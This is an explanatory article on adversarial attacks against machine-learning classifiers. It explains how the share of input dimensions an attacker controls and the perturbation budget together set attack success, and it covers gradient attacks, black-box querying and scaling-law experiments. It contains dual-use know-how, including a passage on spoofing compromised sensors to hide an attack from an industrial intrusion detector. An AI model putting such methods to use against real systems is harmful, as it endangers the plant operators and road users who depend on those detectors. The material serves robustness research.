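# How the number of input dimensions an attacker controls determines the size of adversarial effects

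## What does it mean for an attacker to control some of a model's input dimensions?

A machine-learning model computes an output from a list of numbers. An image classifier, for instance, takes a photograph's pixel values and outputs a label such as "cat". In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately changes the numbers to make the output wrong or to get a particular output. Research on these attacks has mostly assumed that the attacker can change every number in the input, but many real attackers can't. Someone who has broken into one sensor at a water plant, for example, can falsify only that sensor's readings. What such an attacker can achieve depends on how many numbers they control, which ones, and how far they can change them.

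Attacks of this sort are older than deep learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, dates the earliest known work to 1988 and notes that by 2004 two groups had shown the same weakness in the linear classifiers of spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) then reported it in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for very small changes that would produce a different label. The altered photographs looked the same to a person, but the network labelled them "ostrich". Random changes had far less effect. On images of handwritten digits, a searched-for change of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise about sixteen times as large left the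 digits hardly readable and accuracy still at 51%. Defence has remained difficult, and NIST recounts that researchers have repeatedly published defences that held against weak attacks but were then broken by stronger ones.

### Inputs, scores and gradients

An input made of n numbers is a vector, or a point in a space with n dimensions. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image of h by w pixels as a vector of h × w intensities. A colour image needs three times as many numbers because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A grey image of a digit with 28 by 28 pixels therefore has 784 dimensions, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. The readings from a bank of sensors also form a vector, as do the activations with which a language model represents text internally.

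A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. With two classes, the decision for an input x depends only on the difference between the two scores, g(x). The model outputs one class when g(x) is positive and the other when it is negative. The points where g(x) is zero form the decision boundary. The margin at x is the absolute value of g(x), and an attacker has to reduce it to zero before the decision changes.

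The gradient of g is a list of n slopes, one per coordinate. Each slope is the rate at which the score rises when that coordinate increases slightly and the others stay fixed. An attacker can therefore lower the score by slightly decreasing the coordinates with positive slopes and increasing those with negative slopes. Changing the coordinates with the steepest slopes should have the largest effect. Anyone who has the model can compute all the slopes together with little compute by using backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train neural networks.

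Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, define an adversarial example for an input x with correct label y as an input x + δ that lies within a distance ε of x and that the model does not label y. Here δ is the change and ε is the distortion budget. They measure attack success as the share of altered images that the model gets wrong, including images it got wrong before the attack. Their success rate at a budget of zero is therefore the model's ordinary error rate. Other studies begin only with correctly classified images, so success rates from different papers are not always comparable.

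### Measuring the size of a change

The budget needs a measure of distance, and the usual choice is one of the ℓp norms. For p of 1 or more, the norm raises the size of each coordinate's change to the power p, adds these up and takes the p-th root. Take a change to three coordinates, δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4):

- ℓ0 counts the coordinates that differ (strictly speaking it is a count and not a norm): 2.
- ℓ1 adds the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
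- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.

On large inputs, these measures can give very different sizes for the same change. Suppose an attacker shifts all 150,528 values of a colour photograph by 1/255, one step of brightness in a standard image file. The change has a size of about 0.004 in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ2 and 590 in ℓ1. By comparison, changing a single value from 0 to 1 has size 1 in all three.

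Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for preferring ℓ∞ with images: a file with 8 bits per value discards anything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not react when every value changes by less than that. Carlini and Wagner did not endorse a metric, noting that none matches human judgement of similarity perfectly. They measured ℓ0 in whole pixels, counting a pixel as altered if any of its three colour values changed, so one pixel in their count is up to three dimensions here.

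### Two separate limits

An attacker can change only a limited number of dimensions, k, and can change them only by a limited amount, ε. Either limit can prevent an attack that the other would allow.

For example, a model might take three inputs, each between 0 and 1, compute the score g(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 2.5, and approve a request when the score is positive. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a score of 1, so the model approves it. An attacker who wants a refusal must lower the score by at least 1.

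If this attacker controls all three coordinates and has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the best attack lowers every coordinate by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. The attack fails even though the attacker controls every dimension, so success requires a larger budget. Any budget above 1/7, or about 0.143, is enough.

If the attacker has no budget limit but controls only x₃, they can lower it from 0.5 to 0, the end of its valid range, which lowers the score by 0.5. That is too little for the attack to succeed. If they also controlled x₂, it would succeed, because changing both coordinates can lower the score by 1.5.

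Published attacks differ in how many pixels they change. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) pointed out in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* that the usual adversarial image alters all pixels, with a limit on the total change. Their own attack alters very few pixels but doesn't limit how much each one changes.

### Four kinds of limited control

An attack's effect depends on which dimensions the attacker controls, as well as on their number, k. In the toy model, suppose the attacker controls one dimension with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Control of x₁ lowers the score by 1.2, and the attack succeeds. Control of x₂ lowers it by only 0.6 and control of x₃ by 0.3, so both attacks fail. The result therefore depends on what determines which dimension the attacker controls, and studies have made four different assumptions about this.

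Some attackers control a fixed set of coordinates, the same for every input, whether or not those coordinates are useful to them. Compromised sensors are the typical case. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019), the attacker controls the data that k sensors or actuators of an industrial plant send to an intrusion detector. To alter any reading from a sensor, the attacker must take over that sensor, which gives them control of all its readings. This control does not guarantee that they evade detection. If a real attack on the plant makes the water level jump and the attacker keeps reporting the old level, the alarm still goes off because the constant reading does not fit the rest of the plant's behaviour. With optimised false readings, a single flow sensor was enough to hide an attack.

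Current work on vehicles uses the same arrangement. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) divides a vehicle's sensors into a compromised set and an untouched set, and the attacker adds a vector of their choosing to the compromised readings. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the fixed set is a whole type of sensor, so the attacker alters either the camera input or the radar input, never both. *Feature Shift Detection* (2021) defines attack strength as the number of compromised sensors. It adds a second quantity for how well the untouched sensors predict the compromised ones, since two attackers who control the same number of sensors may differ greatly in how easy they are to catch.

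Random sets of coordinates are mainly used in experiments. In the toy model, a random draw picks x₁ one time in three, so the attack succeeds a third of the time. Godfrey and colleagues tested random pixel masks on ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they drew a new random set of k of the 150,528 colour values and let the attack alter only those. Averaging over thousands of images shows how much a typical set of k coordinates helps an attacker. Their motivating case was a system with 500 inputs, of which an attacker can reach 50. Random masks are a reasonable stand-in when the defender does not know which 50, but a poor one when the attacker could influence the choice. Godfrey and colleagues warn that particular subspaces probably allow higher success rates than random ones.

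An attacker who is free to choose which coordinates to change can choose new ones for each input. In the toy model, they always choose x₁ and always win. The few-pixel attack of Su and colleagues works this way on images of 32 by 32 pixels. For each image, it searches for which pixels to change and what colours to give them, so describing one altered pixel takes five numbers, two for its position and three for its colour. Changing one pixel alters only three input dimensions, but the attacker can choose from 1,024 positions. With five pixels, there are about nine trillion possible sets. This choice gives the attacker a large advantage that k alone doesn't measure.

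Finally, the attacker may control combined directions rather than individual coordinates, adding any mixture z₁v₁ + … + zₖvₖ of k fixed patterns v₁, …, vₖ to the input. These mixtures form a subspace, and controlling a fixed set of coordinates is the special case in which each pattern changes only one coordinate. Suppose the toy attacker has one pattern, which changes all three inputs by the same amount. Lowering each input by 0.3 lowers the score by 2.1, easily enough for the attack to succeed. If the pattern instead changes the inputs in the proportions 1, −1 and −2, the effects on the score are 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so adding any multiple of the pattern leaves the score unchanged. In both cases all three coordinates change, so the ℓ0 size of the change is 3 although k is 1.

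Smooth patterns are the best-known example in images. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) uses the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves from broad to very fine, and builds its changes from only the broad waves. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each side of a 224 by 224 image leaves 28 × 28 waves in each of three colours, so k is 2,352, or one sixty-fourth of n. The resulting change spreads over almost the whole image. A later attack on the same principle, *GSBA$^K$* (2025), keeps the lowest quarter along each side, so k is 9,408, or one sixteenth of n.

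### How attackers search for a change

In a real network the slopes change from point to point, so an attacker cannot compute the best change in one go as in the toy model. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an approximation, the fast gradient sign method: compute the gradient once and move every coordinate by the full ε in the harmful direction. The standard refinement is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a general test. Starting from a random point within the budget, it repeats three steps:

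1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) at the current point.
2. Take a small step in the direction that increases the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every coordinate moves by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
3. If the step has left the permitted region, return to the nearest point inside it.

An attacker with partial control follows the same procedure but discards the part of the gradient outside the dimensions they control. In the toy model, an attacker who controls x₂ and x₃ starts from the original input with a budget of 0.4 and takes steps of 0.2. The score is 0.6 lower after one step and 1.2 lower after two, and the model refuses. A third step would exceed the budget, so the projection would cancel it.

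PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist, so a success rate measured with it is a lower bound on what an ideal attacker with the same k and ε could reach. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. PGD is still used. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) applies it to one type of input at a time in a model that takes several, and finds clear differences in how vulnerable they are.

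The difficulty of an attack also depends on the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "ostrich". Targeted attacks are harder, and some targets are harder than others, so Carlini and Wagner reported separate results for the easiest target, the hardest and one picked at random. In their main experiments on small images, Su and colleagues ran a targeted attack towards each of the nine wrong classes and counted an untargeted success if any of them worked.

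All of this assumes access to the gradient. NIST classifies attacks with such access as white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model completely. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. They see the model's confidence in each class in a score-based attack, but only the final label in a decision-based attack. They may also build a substitute model, attack it using gradients, and hope that the result transfers to the target.

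For a black-box attacker, using more dimensions takes more queries to the model. The simplest way to estimate a gradient from scores is to nudge one coordinate at a time and see how the score changes. For a colour photograph, a single gradient takes about 150,000 queries, compared with 2,352 if the attacker considers only the broad waves. Guo and colleagues restricted themselves to these smooth patterns for this reason, although they could have used the other dimensions too. The restriction cut the number of queries that existing black-box attacks needed by a factor of two to four.

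## Why do many small changes add up to a large effect?

In the three-input model, an attacker who lowered every coordinate by 0.1 reduced the score by 0.7, the sum of three small effects. A photograph has thousands of coordinates, so the corresponding sum has thousands of terms. The total can be large even if each term is tiny, as long as the attacker gives all the terms the same sign.

### The largest possible change in a linear score

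A linear score multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results: g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, or w·x + b for short. Adding a change δ to the input moves the score by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, whatever the input was. If the attacker controls only the coordinates in a set S, every other δᵢ is zero and only the weights in S matter. With an ℓp budget of ε, the most the attacker can move the score is

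largest change = ε × (ℓq norm of the weights in S).

Here q is the dual exponent, the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. An ℓ∞ budget therefore goes with the ℓ1 norm of the weights, an ℓ2 budget with their ℓ2 norm, and an ℓ1 budget with their ℓ∞ norm. The proof for these three cases also gives the best change:

- With an ℓ∞ budget, no δᵢ can exceed ε in size, so no term can exceed ε|wᵢ| and the total cannot exceed ε times the sum of the |wᵢ| in S. The attacker reaches this limit by moving every controlled coordinate by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative.
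- With an ℓ2 budget, the change in score is the length of δ, times the length of the list of weights in S, times the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine is at most 1, which the attacker achieves by making each δᵢ proportional to wᵢ.
- With an ℓ1 budget, the total cannot exceed the largest |wᵢ| in S times the summed sizes of the changes, which is at most ε. The attacker spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight.

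For any other p above 1, the bound comes from Hölder's inequality, which generalises the cosine argument. The attacker reaches the bound by making each |δᵢ| proportional to |wᵢ|^(q − 1), again giving δᵢ the same sign as wᵢ. To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

The smallest budget that changes the decision is the margin |g(x)| divided by the ℓq norm of the weights in S, a result that Godfrey and colleagues prove in this form. The three-input model had weights of 4, 2 and 1 and a margin of 1, so an attacker who controls all three inputs needs a budget of 1/7 in ℓ∞, 1/√21 (about 0.22) in ℓ2 or 1/4 in ℓ1.

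The proof also covers attackers who control k patterns v₁, …, vₖ instead of single coordinates. The patterns' effects on the score, w·v₁, …, w·vₖ, then replace the weights. This requires the coefficients of any mixture of patterns to have the same ℓp size as the change they produce. Under ℓ2, that holds whenever the patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

### An example with 10,000 coordinates

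Suppose a model takes a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, so n is 10,000, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The table compares an attacker who controls every pixel with one who controls 100 of them.

| Budget | All 10,000 coordinates | 100 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 | each moves by 0.01, score moves by 1.0 | each moves by 0.01, score moves by 0.01 |
| ℓ2 budget of 1 | each moves by 0.01, score moves by 1.0 | each moves by 0.1, score moves by 0.1 |
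| ℓ1 budget of 1 | one moves by 1, score moves by 0.01 | one moves by 1, score moves by 0.01 |

If an attacker loses control of 99% of the coordinates, the largest effect they can produce falls by a factor of 100 under an ℓ∞ limit and by a factor of 10 under an ℓ2 limit, but stays the same under an ℓ1 limit. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the attacker can't make up for the lost coordinates by changing the others more. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the coordinates together, so the attacker can change each remaining one ten times as much, which recovers part of the loss. An ℓ1 limit is also shared, but each unit of change has the same effect on any coordinate, so putting all the change into one coordinate works as well as spreading it over 10,000.

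If an attacker controls k inputs with equal weights of size a, the largest possible effect is ε × a × k^(1/q), where ε limits the ℓp norm of the change and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The effect grows in proportion to k under ℓ∞, in proportion to √k under ℓ2, and not at all under ℓ1. Real weights are unequal, so the effect also depends on which inputs the attacker controls. For p above 1, the average effect over random sets of k inputs still grows with the same power of k.

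### Why random noise does so little

Now suppose each of the 10,000 pixels moves up or down by 0.01 at random, so each term in the sum is equally likely to be 0.0001 or −0.0001. The terms mostly cancel, and their total is zero on average. Because the variances of independent terms add, the typical size of the total (its standard deviation) is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The aligned attack changes each pixel by the same amount but moves the score by 1.0, which is 100 times that standard deviation.

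The ratio is √n because n aligned terms add up to n times one term, while n random terms add up to about √n times one term. The ratio is exactly√n only when all weights have the same size. In general, it is the ℓ1 norm of the weights divided by their ℓ2 norm, which is at most √n and falls to 1 if only one weight is nonzero. An attacker who controls k coordinates of equal weight has an advantage of √k over noise on those coordinates. In the example, 100 aligned pixels move the score by 0.01, as much as random noise on all 10,000 pixels typically does.

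This helps explain why the network that Szegedy and colleagues tested still classified half the handwritten digits correctly under noise sixteen times as large as their attack. If the network had behaved like a linear score with equal weights on the 784 input dimensions, noise would have needed to be about √784 = 28 times as large as the attack to have a comparable effect.

### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

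A linear model adds up the effects of changes to its inputs, so many small changes can move its score a long way. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, while its effect grows with n. The growth is less steep than the formula suggests, because developers give networks smaller weights when there are more inputs, and because the unattacked score can also grow with n. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, not because they are too nonlinear or overfitted, as researchers had first suspected. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography", because a linear model responds to whatever aligns best with its weights, even when other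 signals in the image are much stronger.

The fast gradient sign method from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses the best ℓ∞ change derived above, with the gradient in place of the weights. It is exactly optimal on a linear model. The paper tested it on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change of 0.25 would be large in a photograph, but people can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank. The same budget made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

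"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that a network trained on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel got 86.2% of the attacked digits wrong, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples. This difference is expected from the sum, because noise that averages to zero hardly moves the score, so training on it does little to change the weights that the attack exploits.

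The linear account also explains why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Any change sufficiently aligned with the gradient will work if it is large enough, so adversarial examples fill broad regions, and models trained on similar data learn similar weights. When the deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that gives a confident answer only close to patterns it has learned. When both were wrong, it agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. Under direct attack, its error rate was 55.4%, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%.

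### What justifies applying the sum to deep networks

Many parts of a deep network are linear, although the network as a whole is not. The most common nonlinear unit, the ReLU, passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between passing values on and outputting zero, the whole network is exactly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that developers choose such units because they make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that the class scores followed straight lines with occasional bends when they moved an image steadily along the attack direction.

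For a curved score, the gradient at x takes the place of w. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2018) states that, to a first approximation, an ℓp attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the ℓq norm of the loss gradient. The approximation is good if the gradient hardly changes over the distance the attacker needs to move the input, which under ℓ2 is roughly the margin divided by the length of the gradient.

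For networks with random weights, as they are before training, mathematicians have proved that it does. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, considered networks with one hidden layer and inputs of ℓ2 length √n. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their argument for smooth units has three steps:

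1. The score is about 1 in size, because it is a sum of many random terms that mostly cancel.
2. The gradient has a length of about 1, so if it stayed constant, a step of length about 1 would be enough to change the sign of the score.
3. Moving a distance R changes the gradient by only about R/√n. Over a step of length 1 in a large input, it is almost constant.

One gradient step therefore changes the decision, and its length is about 1/√n of the input's, or around 1% with 10,000 dimensions. ReLU networks need a different third step in the proof because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches, so Bubeck and colleagues showed that only a few units switch. The proof requires that the hidden layer not be exponentially wide and, with ReLU, that it also be somewhat wider than the input. In experiments on 10,000 combinations of random network and random input, when the input and the hidden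 layer both had more than about 50 dimensions, one step changed the output's sign every time. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the proof to any fixed number of layers, provided no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. It also found that if the depth grows quickly enough with n, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, leaving no decision for an attacker to change. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proved the one-step result for two-layer networks with a much wider range of units.

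The newest extension is to convolutional networks, the classic design for images, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that one gradient step about 1/√n as long as the input is again enough to produce an adversarial example. They note that a shorter step is essentially impossible, since even a random linear score requires a change of that size. Their proof covers smooth units but not ReLU, which they conjecture behaves the same way.

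None of these proofs applies to a trained network, and Bartlett and colleagues explicitly left that case open. The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using several kinds of defensive training. They then attacked the networks with PGD at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever training method had produced it. Training that penalised large gradients also protected the networks about as well as training on PGD examples did, with the same loss of accuracy. If the attacks had relied heavily on curvature, penalising the gradient alone should have given less protection. Godfrey and colleagues also interpreted their results as support for local linearity, because the success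 of attacks on trained image classifiers varied with k and ε much as the linear formula predicts.

### Where the approximation fails

The evidence is weaker for larger budgets. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, cites results for the one-step attack on ImageNet photographs in which the error rate stayed at around 63–69% as the budget grew from 2 to 32. A linear score would have moved sixteen times as far, which should have pushed many of the remaining images over the boundary. The gradient at the original image evidently stopped being a good guide well before the attack reached its full budget.

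On a linear score, an iterative attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) can't beat a single full step, because the gradient is the same everywhere and recomputing it gives no new information. On real networks, PGD does better than a single step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raises this as an objection to the linear account and suggests that local nonlinearity is a critical factor. The objection is sound but limited, because it mainly shows that the one-step calculation underestimates what an attacker can do, and it doesn't remove the vulnerability that the calculation finds.

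Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around CIFAR-10 images for the shortest change that altered the label, then repeated the search at right angles to all the directions already found, up to 50 directions. A linear model with ten classes would have at most nine such directions (ignoring the limits on pixel values), since only nine boundaries separate the correct class from the others. In the trained networks, all 50 directions led to a boundary, and the distance to it grew slowly from one direction to the next. The boundaries curved noticeably more within these adversarial subspaces than within random ones. A linear formula should therefore work better for an attacker with a random set of dimensions than for one who has picked the most damaging directions. Training on adversarial examples made the boundaries flatter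 and more distant.

Researchers also disagree about why the gradients are so easy to exploit. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say the field has no consensus on the fundamental mechanism. They propose superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so a change aimed at one feature disturbs others. In small models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. For a larger image network, they showed only that training for robustness changes superposition. This explanation competes with the view that linearity is the root cause, but it doesn't conflict with the sum, which describes what an attacker can do with a given gradient.

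The approximation fails most sharply in networks trained only against one-step attacks. Such training can appear to go well and then suddenly fail, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, while the network still resisted the one-step attack. *SORA* (2026) found that networks in this state can label one-step adversarial images more accurately than unaltered ones. They have learned to resist only changes of exactly the size used in training, so the loss curves strongly even along the attack direction. Their gradient at the original image is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve, and a failed one-step attack is no evidence that they are robust.

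## How much more distortion does an attacker with fewer dimensions need?

On a linear score with equal weights, an attacker who controls k of the n inputs and has a budget of ε can produce an effect proportional to ε × k^(1/q), where q is the dual exponent of the norm that limits the change. To match the effect of controlling all n inputs, the attacker needs a budget (n/k)^(1/q) times as large. Trained networks are not linear, so it takes experiments to find out whether they follow this rule. Two studies have tested it on image classifiers.

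### Distance to the boundary in a random subspace

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) drew k random directions and let the attacker add any combination of them to an image. The attacker could not choose this subspace, but made the most damaging change available within it. Such a change usually alters every pixel a little, unlike a change to k random pixels.

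Let r be the ℓ2 length of the shortest change that alters the decision when the attacker controls all n input dimensions. In a random k-dimensional subspace, the shortest such change is about √(n/k) × r long. If k is 1, the attacker can only move along a single random direction, and the factor is √n, or about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If k is 1% of n, the factor is 10.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the proof has four steps:

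1. With full control, the shortest change is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector w. In the subspace, it is the margin divided by the length of w's projection, the part of w that lies in the subspace. The margin cancels when we compare the two, so only the share of w's length that survives the projection matters.
2. That share depends only on the angle between w and the subspace. Choosing a random subspace for a fixed w therefore gives the same odds as fixing the subspace as the first k coordinates and choosing a random direction for w.
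3. Scale w to length 1. The squares of its n coordinates then add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/n, so the first k squares add up to k/n on average.
4. When k is large, this sum is rarely far from its average. The projection therefore has a length of about √(k/n), and the shortest change is about √(n/k) times as long as with full control.

Fawzi and colleagues also bound how much the result varies between random subspaces. For k of at least 250, the shortest change lies between about 0.9 and 1.14 times √(n/k) × r in at least 90% of random subspaces. These multipliers depend on k but not on n. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the boundary with each other class, and the guaranteed probability falls as the number of classes grows.

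### How flat the boundary has to be

A curved boundary can bend away from an attacker who doesn't take the shortest path to it. An attacker confined to a small subspace moves at a large angle to that path and travels a long way, so a slight curve that would hardly affect a direct attack can greatly increase the distortion the attacker needs.

Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature by finding, at each point on the boundary and on each side, the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it. They defined the curvature as 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. Their theorem requires this radius to be at least about 5n/k times r, the distance from the image to the boundary. For an attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions, that is about 500 times r. If this condition holds, the shortest change is between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(n/k) × r, apart from the same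 allowance for luck.

The condition applies to the boundary between two classes at a time, so sharp corners where several classes meet do not violate it. It also does not apply to classes whose boundaries are far from the image. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of trained networks and found the boundaries close to straight except at the corners. These plots make the condition plausible but do not establish it, because the researchers did not estimate the curvature itself, which is difficult in so many dimensions.

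Their direct measurements are stronger evidence. For each of four trained networks and each subspace size, they searched for the shortest successful change on 1,000 images, with a new random subspace for every image. LeNet is a small, early convolutional network, and the two VGG networks are larger ones trained on ImageNet photographs. The table shows how many times longer the shortest change was, on average, than with full control.

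| Network and images | k = n/4 | k = n/16 | k = n/64 | k = n/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, √(n/k) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| LeNet, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 10.4 |

The averages were within 10% of the prediction in every case, but single images varied more when k was small. At k = n/100, the standard deviation was about a third of the predicted value for the digits and 6% for VGG-F. Step 4 of the proof would suggest this difference, since k is then about 8 for a digit and about 1,500 for a photograph.

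Fawzi and colleagues concluded that a classifier that is highly vulnerable to an attacker with full control is also vulnerable to changes that are mostly random and only slightly adversarial. In one demonstration, they restricted the attack to a subspace built from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, with n/k equal to 228. The rule predicts that the attacker then needs a change about 15 times as long as with full control. The attack still changed the label, and the photograph looked the same as before. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because a subspace built from words isn't random.

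The rule also extends the results for untrained networks. Daniely and Mehalel proved that a random convolutional network has adversarial changes about 1/√n as long as the input. Multiplying this length by √(n/k) gives 1/√k, so an attacker who controls 100 random directions would need a change about 10% as long as the input, whatever the input dimension. This assumes the network stays close to linear over the longer step, which their proof does not cover.

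### From distances to success rates

An ideal attack with budget ε succeeds on every image whose shortest successful change is no longer than ε. If cutting the attacker from n to k dimensions makes every image's shortest change √(n/k) times as long, the attack needs a budget √(n/k) times as large to reach any given success rate. Godfrey and colleagues looked for this scaling directly and extended the question to ℓ∞, which Fawzi and colleagues had not covered.

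They used three image classifiers of increasing size. The smallest was a two-layer convolutional network for handwritten digits, with an ordinary accuracy of 98.95%. The second was a nine-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 91.72%. The largest was ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network for ImageNet, with an accuracy of 72.84%. They tested the first two with 32 budgets and 32 values of k on the whole validation set, and ResNet-50 with eight of each on 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images.

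They ran 16 steps of PGD on a random set of k coordinates, redrawn for each image. With some standard step-size settings, the attack never reached the edge of the permitted region, so its real budget was well below the stated one. They therefore scaled the step size to the budget and, under ℓ∞, also adjusted it for k. Without this, a weakness in the search could have looked like an effect of dimension.

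The success curves for different k were far apart when plotted against the budget ε. When Godfrey and colleagues multiplied each budget by k/n for ℓ∞, or by √(k/n) for ℓ2, the curves almost coincided for all three networks. Success in these experiments is therefore approximately a function of one quantity, ε(k/n)^(1/q), even though both the budget and the number of dimensions limit the attacker. Godfrey and colleagues did not try to find a formula for that function, so the law converts one attacker's budget into another's but does not predict the success rate.

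Repeating the ℓ2 experiment on handwritten digits with random directions of the kind Fawzi and colleagues used gave similar results. The agreement between the two studies is reassuring because they measured different things. One measured the shortest change for each image, and the other measured the success of a fixed attack across many images.

The evidence that the curves align is visual, and the plots for random coordinates have no error bars. Godfrey and colleagues had planned to reshuffle the subspaces over several runs, but a coding mistake kept them the same in every run. They argue that large errors are unlikely when the curves agree so closely. That is reasonable for the rising part of the curves, but agreement at very small budgets is not evidence of alignment, because every curve for a given network starts at the same height.

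This starting height is the network's ordinary error rate, about 1% for the digits, 8% for CIFAR-10 and 27% for ImageNet. If the images the network already misclassified stay misclassified under attack, a reported success rate of 64% on ImageNet means that the attack changed about half of the correct answers.

### Deriving the law

An attack on a linear score succeeds if the margin is at most ε times the ℓq norm of the weights in the controlled set S. We therefore need to know how large this norm is for a random set of k coordinates.

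Each coordinate is in S with probability k/n, so the sum of |wᵢ|^q over S is on average exactly k/n times the sum over all n coordinates, for any weights. The q-th root of this average gives a typical norm of (k/n)^(1/q) times the full norm, and the attack succeeds if the margin is at most ε(k/n)^(1/q) times the full norm. For a given model and set of images, success then depends on ε and k only through ε(k/n)^(1/q).

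Godfrey and colleagues take the root and write the result as an equality for the average norm, but that equality is guaranteed only when q is 1, the ℓ∞ case. Otherwise, the average of the roots is smaller than the root of the average, unless every random set gives the same sum. Suppose the weights are 4, 2 and 1, and the attacker controls one of the three dimensions, chosen at random. Under ℓ2, the average square is (16 + 4 + 1)/3 = 7, a third of the total of 21. Its root is about 2.65, but the average norm is (4 + 2 + 1)/3, or about 2.33.

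The error can be much larger. If one coordinate had all the weight, an attacker with a random 1% of the coordinates would have an average norm of 1% of the full one, whereas the formula gives 10%. The gap disappears when k is large and many coordinates have similar weights, because every random set then has nearly the same total. This similarity also justifies a second approximation, in which Godfrey and colleagues replace each image's actual norm with the average norm. The ℓ2 curves align closely, which suggests that these networks' gradients are spread over many pixels.

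### The exchange rate between dimensions and budget

Under the law, an attacker who controls k of the n input dimensions needs n/k times the ℓ∞ budget, or √(n/k) times the ℓ2 budget, to match an attacker who controls all n.

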